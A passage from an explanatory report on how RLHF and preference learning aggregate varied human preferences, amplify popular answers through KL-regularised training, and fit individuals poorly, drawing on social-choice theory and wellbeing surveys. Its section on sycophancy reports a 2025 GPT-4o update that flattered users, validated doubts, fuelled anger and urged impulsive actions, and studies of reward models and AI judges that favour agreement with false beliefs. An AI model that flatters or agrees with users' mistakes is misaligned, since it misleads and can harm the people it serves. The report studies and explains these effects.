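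The standard method does worse. When it can choose any answer, it follows the Borda count, and Gölz and colleagues' upper bound for that rule is the square of the limit, or about 5.5. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since reduced the bound to twice the limit, or about 4.7. For large β, the true figure is close to β, so the bound can't be lowered much further.

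Developers restrict how far post-training can move an assistant from the model they started with, and the loss can then grow exponentially with β. Take three answers, A, B and C, and again let β be 4.60. For 95 per cent of people, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth nothing. The other 5 per cent value only B, at 1. If nearly all the comparisons are against C, B wins 5.9 per cent of them, mostly because of the people who value it, and A wins 5.0 per cent, so the reward model scores B above A. That does no harm if the assistant can answer C. But if the original model almost never writes C and the restriction keeps it that way, training pushes the assistant from A towards B. The average utility of B is 0.05, compared with about 0.21 for A.

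Gölz and colleagues built that case around a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to write. They leave open how badly the standard method can perform when the pairs come from the model itself, as they often do. If the developer's choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, the distortion has no upper bound. They note that Chatbot Arena, whose leaderboard uses the same formula, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

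These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the distortion of a commercial assistant. Distortion is also based on average utility. In the three-lives example, unrestricted Nash learning would select the comfortable life every time, because that life beats both alternatives, so 45 per cent of people would get their last choice. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

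### What Arrow's theorem adds

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. The collective ranking must be consistent. It must place one option above another if everyone prefers that option. Its order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one person may dictate the result.

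The Borda count fails the condition about pairs of options. Removing the eventful life reverses the order of the comfortable and purposeful lives, although no one's opinion of those two has changed.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that nobody can combine varied preferences without imposing value choices. She concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly, since Arrow considered rankings of separate options, while reward models learn continuous scores from probabilistic choices. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, examine such differences in detail. One difference, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises it, is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast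 range of related answers and changes as the data comes in.

Gârbacea's conclusion is sound if it means only that a developer has to choose a rule and that the choice favours some people. It doesn't follow that every shared model must be incoherent or unfair, because Arrow's theorem is about rankings without intensities. If a developer knew how much each person valued each option, on a common scale, she could add up the values. The comfortable and purposeful lives would then keep the same order whether or not the eventful life was on the list. But preference pairs don't supply those values, and it is far from clear that one person's 0.6 could ever be compared with another's.

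### Who asks which question

So far, everyone has compared the same options, but in many datasets users write their own prompts and then choose between the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a user's aims then affect both what she asks and which reply she prefers, which makes those aims what statisticians call a confounder.

In the paper's example, a group of medical experts among ordinary users ask about specialised topics and like the technical replies they get. A reward model may learn that technical replies are good for such topics, when the data shows only that experts like them. A patient who asks about the same rare disease would then get a technical reply better suited to her doctor.

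A reward model could make the same mistake with questions about how to live. People who ask how to quit a job and travel may mostly be people who want an eventful life, and they will tend to prefer encouraging replies. A cautious man who has just lost his job and asks a similar question would get encouragement too, because the reward model has learned what the usual askers prefer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how serious this can be on an extended version of hh-rlhf, in which every pair of replies has one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They treated the two standards as the aims of two groups of users and varied how closely a user's aim matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, as it is in the original dataset, helpfulness-minded users judged only replies to ordinary requests, and harmlessness-minded users judged only replies to prompts meant to provoke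 harm. When models trained on these judgments had to predict each group's preferences on the other group's prompts, their accuracy fell to just below 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

The models did this badly even though the researchers gave them each user's aim, which real developers usually don't know. Accuracy improved when the training data included more users judging prompts of the other type, and it improved further in models designed to separate aims from prompts. When the data included no such users, none of the designs worked.

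A reward model can also confuse two qualities of an answer, even when users don't differ. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters. In one version of the training data, the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on. The reward model was right on 67.8 per cent of pairs with a similar correlation, but on only 59.7 per cent of pairs where one quality tended to be high when the other was low. A model trained mostly on examples of lives that are both comfortable and purposeful might likewise be unable to tell whether people were choosing comfort or purpose.

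Assigning prompts to people at random would remove the confounding but not the disagreement. The reward model would still have to combine the cautious man's preferences with the traveller's, but it would at least have evidence about what the cautious man wants.

### When a compromise is the right answer

There is good reason for the purposeful life to win in the three-lives example, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 per cent of people rank the comfortable life last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. Many people would want a rule like that if their town could build only one park. A developer who has to write one default answer for strangers is in a similar position, and passing over the majority's favourite may be fair to everyone else.

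The value of the compromise depends on how much people like their second choice. If the 55 per cent find a purposeful life almost as good as a comfortable one, they lose little and the others gain a lot. In the first of the two populations above, they value a purposeful life at only 0.2, and the compromise halves the average. The labels are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to defend the compromise. It is also hard to defend if the winner depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect, because then no one has weighed the two sides' interests.

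A compromise is harder to justify when people don't have to share the same outcome. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) imagine two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy for everyone, including one that picks at random, has an average value of one half. A policy that can tell the types apart and gives each the response it wants has an average value of 1, so treating everyone the same loses half of the possible benefit.

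Brodkey and colleagues also used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained several learners on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to check how well each policy served them. Both learners with a single policy for everyone raised average satisfaction above the level from a randomly picked coffee, but lowered it for several groups defined by features such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed policy would have given 1.28 times as much satisfaction as Nash learning did. For random coffee, the ratio was 1.12.

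The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes were unusual, so the harm to a typical group is probably smaller. Neither learner was a standard reward model, and taste in coffee is much simpler than views on how to live. Still, the study shows with human ratings that a policy can improve the average while leaving some groups worse off than if it had learned nothing.

Gârbacea argues that training on combined preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, she expects the model to become direct and suit the 40 per cent badly. Some standards should still be the same for everybody, because a wrong dose of medicine can harm people whatever they think about adventure. She would keep shared safety rules in any personalised system.

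A later section discusses how far developers should go towards separate models for separate people, but a single model can already make some distinctions. If a nurse asks an assistant whether night work is bad for her, and it knows nothing else about her, a cautious, moderate answer is reasonable. Once she has explained that she chose nights, sleeps well and likes the quiet wards, the assistant no longer needs to give the answer that would best suit everyone who might have asked.

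## How training exaggerates the popular answer

A reward model's scores affect an assistant only when developers train it to raise them. In the three-lives example, the purposeful life scored only 0.28 points more than the comfortable one. With a strong training setting, an assistant that starts out recommending each life a third of the time could end up recommending the purposeful life 94 per cent of the time. The comfortable life, which 55 per cent of people put first, would get almost all of the remaining 6 per cent. The eventful life would come up about once in 20,000 answers, although 15 per cent of people want it most.

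### How a small lead grows

Developers want the assistant to score highly without moving far from the reference model, which is the assistant as it was before this stage. An assistant that moved too far could learn to write strange text that happens to exploit the reward model's errors. So developers maximise the average score minus a penalty:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained assistant answers prompt *x* with *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is that probability for the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) over the trained assistant's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the previous section, which measured how consistently people choose.

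One policy maximises this quantity:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π\* gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL penalty is smallest when π equals π\*, which confirms the result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula, but its β is the inverse of this one.

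When we compare two answers, *Z* cancels, so the odds of one against the other are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(score gap / β). If 60 people in 100 prefer the first answer, the Bradley-Terry score gap is log(60/40), or 0.405. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, a β of 1 makes the assistant give the first answer 60 per cent of the time, which matches the population. A β of 0.1 turns the gap into 4.05 and the odds into about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the first answer 98.3 per cent of the time. Each of the other 40 people would have to ask about 59 times, on average, to see the answer they prefer.

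| People who prefer the answer | Assistant's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 59.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |

The result also depends on how often the reference model gives the popular answer. If it does so only 1 per cent of the time, the same 60 to 40 preference raises that share to 37 per cent at a β of 0.1. An answer that the reference model never gives will stay at zero, however strongly people prefer it.

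Some developers skip this training and have the model draft several answers, score them all and show the user the best. Shapira and colleagues find that this exaggerates the popular answer in a similar way, with the number of drafts in place of 1/β. If the model is equally likely to write either of two answers, six drafts will include the higher-scoring one 98.4 per cent of the time, and the user will see it. This is true whether the preference is 51 to 49 or 90 to 10, because the reward model only has to score one answer higher than the other.

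Developers often want this exaggeration. If 60 per cent of annotators notice that a dose of medicine is wrong and 40 per cent miss it, an assistant that gives the right dose 98 per cent of the time is much better than one that copies the annotators. But the formula applies equally to a minority that is mistaken and a minority that wants a different life.

The percentages describe an ideal end point that real training only approximates. A developer who stops early or sets a high β will get less exaggeration. Real answers also differ in many ways at once, so few choices are as simple as this one.

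### A taste for familiar text

The formula exaggerates anything that affects the score, including raters' habits that have little to do with an answer's quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such habit, typicality bias, which is the tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists had already found this tendency in other settings, and it carries over into the labels that developers train on. *Verbalized Sampling* presents this bias as a central cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving nearly the same answer to a request that allows many.

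Testing for typicality bias requires a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the raters. A base model, which has had only pretraining, can provide one because it gives higher probability to text that resembles its training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tended to favour the more probable answers even among answers matched on correctness.

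Suppose this taste adds α × log π_ref(*y* | *x*) to every answer's score, where α measures how much raters care about familiarity. The formula then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. For example, suppose people would otherwise like two answers to a question about retirement equally, and the reference model gives the usual one, about travel and grandchildren, 70 per cent of the time. With an invented α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the power is 3 and the usual answer's share rises to 93 per cent, even if nobody thinks it's better advice.

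Collecting more labels wouldn't help, since a reward model that estimated people's preferences perfectly would include their taste for familiarity. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that mode collapse is not guaranteed. Some models give more varied answers than the target, and training on examples can bring models closer to the target whether their answers vary too much or too little.

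Models now often replace people as judges of other models' writing. If post-training made them favor predictable text as well as write it, each generation would reward the next for being predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the version from each stage of training write very short stories, then judge pairs of stories by the other family.

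The stories became more predictable after training. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0 to 9.2 per cent less surprising per word fragment than those of their own base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24 to 25 per cent. In both families, almost all of the drop came when the models were trained to imitate example answers. The next stage, training on preference pairs, slightly raised the stories' surprise scores under the other family's base model, but lowered them further under each family's own fully trained model.

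When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked judges which of two stories was better, training didn't raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out a rise of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Training had a much stranger effect on how judges applied the word "creative". When asked which was more creative, one Zephyr judge chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87 per cent of the time.

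This doesn't refute typicality bias, which is a claim about human raters, but it suggests that small models can learn to write predictably without learning to reward predictability. The study also raises the possibility that people favour familiar text partly because it is more coherent. When the researchers made stories less predictable by having the model choose words more randomly, some stopped making sense. They had similar trouble when they picked out ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight pairs and four were chosen to be extreme. But the test of typicality bias matched answers on correctness, which doesn't necessarily match them on coherence, so some of the preference for familiar text could be a reasonable preference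 for text that makes sense.

### Errors in the score

A reward model can also learn to favor features that its annotators don't prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The study then compared the choices of seven preference models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature. Four of the models were reward models, and the other three were general assistants, such as GPT-4o, asked to act as judges.

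Across the features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The rate varied widely by feature. Reward models strongly preferred answers with lists, but so did people, and the two conflicted in only about 15 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than half.

The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from weak patterns in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but clearly positively with the reward model's (0.36). So some exaggeration can occur while the reward model is learning, before anyone uses it to train an assistant. Any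 unjustified advantage it gives jargon then becomes part of *r* in exp(*r*/β).

A majority of three people is a noisy standard, and some of the conflicts must be the people's mistakes. The questions on vagueness came from research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse. If reward models also favour vague advice on how to live, they would reward advice that suits almost everyone a little, such as "Make time for what matters". They would score it higher than a plan for sleeping through the day in a flat above a school, which would help a night-shift nurse a great deal but be useless to most other people.

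### Do models converge on one answer?

If training makes a slightly more popular answer almost the only one, assistants should repeat themselves on requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To compare the answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two embeddings is close to 1 when the answers say much the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

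When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models gave the same reply, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though models from one company may well share training data.

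Jiang and colleagues also collected judgments from 25 people on every item. Preference datasets typically have only a few labels per item, which makes it hard to tell disagreement from carelessness. For 50 of the requests, people gave 18,750 ratings of single answers on a five-point scale and made 12,500 comparisons between pairs. They often disagreed, and on some pairs they split almost evenly across all the options.

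The researchers then checked how closely the scores from six leading reward models followed the average human rating. The correlation was weaker among answers with similar average ratings and among answers that people disagreed about. Some of this drop would be expected however good the reward models were. Answers with similar ratings leave little variation for the scores to match, and when raters disagree, their average tends to fall in the middle of the scale, which also reduces the variation. Jiang and colleagues got consistent results with other ways of selecting the answers, but those may not remove the problem.

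The practical concern still stands, because a reward model can mistakenly give different scores to two equally liked answers. If it puts one 0.3 points ahead, a β of 0.1 turns an even split into 95 to 5. People would then see that answer almost every time, even though they liked both equally.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the evidence for convergence, starting with the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, plotted the answers in two dimensions and seen two main groups, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and 3.3 per cent mentioned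 weaving, followed by many rarer comparisons. So the second group is mostly an artefact of the plot, but the first is even more dominant than the original description suggests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, friendship and hope.

Their second objection is that the baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. The baseline of about 0.1 is the similarity between answers to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call it only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence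 remains after the correction.

Neither paper compares the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. If most people would do the same when asked for a metaphor for time, the models may be reproducing a human habit faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, and they did not re-examine the finding about reward models.

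Even if the convergence is real, it may not come from preference training. Jiang and colleagues don't try to separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and models learning from one another's output. Their results fit the formula, but pretraining text that often mentioned rivers could also explain them.

### When agreement is the popular answer

Training can exaggerate raters' preference for agreement, as it can any other preference. This can make an assistant sycophantic, which can look like the opposite of exaggerating the popular answer because a flattering assistant tells different users different things.

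On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

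OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in scoring could turn an assistant that usually corrects a user's mistake into one that usually agrees with it. In an invented example, correcting the mistake initially scores 0.1 points more than agreeing with it. If the assistant was equally likely to do either before training, and β is 0.1, it agrees 27 per cent of the time after training. If a new signal adds 0.2 points to agreement, it agrees 73 per cent of the time.

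The automated evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. Users' approval had also helped train the model, so it was a poor way to catch any fault that training on approval had introduced. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment and hasn't published the data outsiders would need to check it.

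Shapira and colleagues worked out when training will increase sycophancy. For a prompt in which the user believes something false, they divide the reference model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(*r*/β) is higher among the agreeing answers, where *r* is an answer's score and a smaller β means heavier training. With light training, agreement increases if the agreeing answers have the higher average score. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it.

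Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. If it gets 60 per cent of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1 per cent in the tenth, where the user's mistake is glaring, it wins 54 per cent of all votes. But a Bradley-Terry score depends on log-odds, and the heavy loss pulls the average log-odds down to about −0.09. Light training on these labels would make the assistant agree less.

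Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, for example as a tentative suggestion. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of drafts made the model agree with the false belief more often. On the other prompts, which were the majority, it made the model correct the user more often.

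In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examine how strongly people's own choices favour agreement. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so they had a language model identify the claims users made in three preference datasets, judge whether each claim was valid, and rate how far each answer agreed with it. The model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test cases. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

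| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The Community Alignment dataset, which samples annotators from five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no overall preference for agreement. The other two datasets show a modest preference, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

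But in those two datasets, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is close to the 60 per cent that the formula can turn into 98. A modest preference in the data could therefore still have a large effect on the assistant, depending on what the reward model learns. A reward model that learns to favour agreement when the user is right will do little harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may instead teach it to favour agreement in general.

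The preference for agreeable answers is also stronger than average in some cases. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in hh-rlhf. In Community Alignment, its loss rate was higher by 2.3 points. A woman who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother is asking this kind of question, and training mainly on the Chatbot Arena votes would push a model more toward telling her that she was.

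Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason for such differences: people may like answers that match their own beliefs, and the person who wrote a prompt is the most likely to share a mistake in it. They predict that labels from prompt-writers will produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own prompts, so the 23.4 points fit the prediction. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, annotators and available answers, so only an experiment could show whether voting on one's own prompts is the cause.

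Training may reward flattery more when automated judges replace people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to agree more with the user, people and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time. General-purpose assistants acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

Developers also have to write instructions for an automated judge, and they are likely to describe attractive qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that would lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model against scoring rules that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the rules emphasised the values than when they played them down. This effect is small, given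 that the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

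## How well the learned picture fits a particular person

Training that exaggerates a popular answer does little harm to people who wanted that answer anyway. The sixth claim in the chain, that the learned picture fits individuals poorly, therefore needs evidence that people differ in what a good life is for them and that models miss these differences. Surveys provide a good deal of evidence about how people differ. The evidence about models comes mostly from recent studies in which language models predicted people's life satisfaction or answered questions in place of particular individuals.

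### Which life people would choose

The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of good life. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* (Wirz, Eden and colleagues, 2025) summarises them and then applies them to film and television. A happy life is comfortable, joyful and secure, and money, time and good relationships make it easier to have. A meaningful life has purpose and coherence, often rests on moral principles or religion, and contributes something to society. A psychologically rich life, according to *A psychologically rich life* (2022), contains varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective.

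Those experiences needn't be pleasant. *An Infectious Silver Lining* (Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen, 2022) describes a survey of people who had just left an escape room, where players solve puzzles to get out. Players who escaped rated happiness and meaning higher than players who failed. Ratings for richness were unrelated to escaping but rose with how difficult people had found the game. In related studies, readers of obituaries judged lives with drama and misfortune to be richer but less happy.

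Oishi and his colleagues asked almost 4,000 people in nine countries to choose between a happy, a meaningful and a rich life. The happy life was the most popular choice in every country. Between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent of people in each country chose it, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent chose the meaningful life, according to Scientific American. Wirz and colleagues report that an average of 14 per cent chose the rich life, ranging from 6.7 per cent in Singapore to 16.8 per cent in Germany. According to Quartz, the rich life was no more popular in wealthier or Western countries than elsewhere, and about 16 per cent chose it in Japan, Korea and India.

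An assistant that assumed everyone wanted a happy life would therefore be wrong about the first choice of 30 to 50 per cent of people, depending on the country. The invented shares in the three-lives example (55, 30 and 15 per cent) fall within the survey's ranges, although the example's result also depended on people's second choices.

A forced choice makes people look more different than they are, since most would presumably like some of each. In the same survey, ratings of happiness and meaning had correlations from 0.23 to 0.68 across countries, and ratings of meaning and richness from 0.34 to 0.59. Someone who values one of either pair usually values the other too, and may lose little from advice aimed at the wrong one. Happiness and richness were less reliably related, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.51.

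Another paper by Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen, *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life* (2022), avoids the forced choice. They asked 707 Swedes to rate from 1 to 10 how important it was that their lives had each quality. They also asked about "welfare", which covered economic security, the capability for good health, access to what one needs and the opportunity to do what one wants.

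| Quality | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Welfare | 8.24 |
| Happiness | 7.68 |
| Meaning | 7.36 |
| Psychological richness | 6.46 |

Welfare, which the nine-country survey hadn't offered as a choice, scored highest. But the correlations matter more than the averages for individual fit. The importance people gave to happiness and the importance they gave to richness correlated at only 0.05, which could easily be chance. So an assistant that learned a user cares a lot about comfort and stability would still know almost nothing about how much she wants an eventful life.

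The Swedish figures are rough because the researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements and put several adjectives in each question. Someone who wanted a pleasant life but not a simple one had to give a single number for both. In a further survey of 710 Swedes, adding richness to happiness, welfare and meaning narrowly failed to improve predictions of how good people thought their lives were. It did improve the predictions when 663 others compared themselves with the median person.

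The three lives also feel different to the people living them. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, asked 158 students and 435 American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month, then looked for the few that best predicted each kind of life. Happiness, satisfaction and a relative lack of regret marked a happy life in both samples, while hope and passion marked a meaningful one. The best predictors of a rich life included delight among the students, thrill among the adults, and grief in both groups.

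Grief contributed very little among the students, and only when the analysis controlled for the other emotions. It is unclear whether grief enriches a life or whether people with varied lives have more to lose. But a system that learned about flourishing from uplifting material would probably treat grief as a sign that something had gone wrong, and for some people it would be mistaken.

People may also differ in how much happiness they want. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues that aiming for the highest possible level is mainly an ideal of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In its example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, told the Japanese government to address its students' comparatively low life satisfaction. The students' average was above the midpoint of the scale, and the OECD's experts hadn't considered that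 people in Japan might idealise happiness less. An assistant that tried to maximise every user's satisfaction would likewise be assuming that they all want as much happiness as possible.

### Whether the same things satisfy everyone

Even two people who want the same kind of life may need different things to get it. In *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*, Emorie Beck and colleagues (2025) used surveys that followed 40,074 people in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Australia for up to 33 years. Participants repeatedly rated their lives as a whole and, according to UC Davis' *The Secret to Happiness Lies Within You, Or Society — Or Both*, their health, income, housing, work and relationships.

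Some psychologists hold the "bottom-up" view that becoming happier with her job or home makes a person happier with her life. Others hold the "top-down" view that her general outlook shapes how she rates her job and home. Beck and colleagues tested both views separately for each person by checking whether changes in the rating of life overall tended to come before or after changes in the ratings of its parts.

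Between 41.4 and 50.8 per cent of participants showed mainly one-way links, and between 19.3 and 25.9 per cent mainly two-way links. The researchers found no clear connection for others. Beck describes the bottom-up, top-down, two-way and unclear groups as roughly equal in size. A single model of the whole population gave different results from the individual models.

Suppose two men dislike their jobs. The first is in the bottom-up group, so finding better work should improve his life as a whole. The second is in the top-down group. He may soon find a new job as dull as the old one, and therapy might help him more. "Find work you enjoy" could be excellent advice on average and still do nothing for the second man.

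Beck and colleagues warn that individual patterns are hard to distinguish from random error. Each person supplies at most a few dozen ratings, so some people will seem to differ by chance. *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction* also found that overall satisfaction and satisfaction with particular parts of life influence each other, and it cites earlier research in which the importance of each part varied between people, cultures and stages of life. It seems safe to conclude that the links differ between people, but it may not yet be possible to tell reliably which pattern a given person has.

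### Predicting satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well language models predict individual people's life satisfaction. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. They wrote a short description of each person, including age, sex, education, income, health, employment, country and how free the person felt. They then gave the descriptions to four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) and asked each to predict the person's satisfaction score.

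For comparison, the researchers used linear regression, which predicts a score by adding up a fixed contribution from each characteristic, and a variant called Lasso that drops unhelpful characteristics. They fitted both methods to data from 80 per cent of the people and used them to predict satisfaction for the other 20 per cent. The table gives the average distance between predicted and reported satisfaction.

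| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Linear regression and Lasso | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 |

Claude's error was between those of the other language models. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that the 0.43-point gap between regression and Gemma is about as large as the effect of a major life event such as unemployment or marriage.

Regression had a large advantage because it was trained on the reported satisfaction of about 51,000 people in the same survey, while the language models were given none of those reports. The prompts also used a scale from 0 to 10 instead of the survey's 1 to 10, which may have added slightly to the models' errors. Even regression missed by 1.37 points on average, which is a lot when most people are deciding between a 6 and an 8. Much of what makes one person more satisfied than another isn't in these descriptions.

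Every method was least accurate for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, who might most need help. Errors were smallest for people between 6 and 8 and rose again for those at 10. Uncertain predictions from any method tend to fall near the middle and so miss the extremes, but this pattern was stronger in the language models.

### What the models got wrong about a good life

Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on people's reported scores and on each model's predictions to see which characteristics the models relied on. If health were as strongly related to a model's predictions as to people's reported scores, for example, the two coefficients for health would match.

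All four models gave too little weight to the difference between low and high incomes and to perceived freedom, meaning how much choice and control people feel they have over their lives. All except Claude predicted that satisfaction would rise strongly with education, although education makes little difference among otherwise similar people. The models exaggerated the benefit of caring about democracy and the harm done by unemployment and poor health.

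This resembles what popular and positive sources might produce. People praise education in public far more often than they describe the relief of being able to decide things for themselves. Pataranutaporn and colleagues similarly suggest that the models repeat associations common in public discussion. The study didn't examine any training text, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for individual characteristics, reported satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru reported more satisfaction than their circumstances suggested, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe reported less. The models' estimates for other countries were mostly within half a point of the United States, and Llama's were within 0.2 points, even though every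 description named the country. Some of the models' estimates placed the three Latin American countries below the United States.

Satisfaction also rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, where extra money makes a bigger difference, but the models predicted almost the same slope for rich and poor countries.

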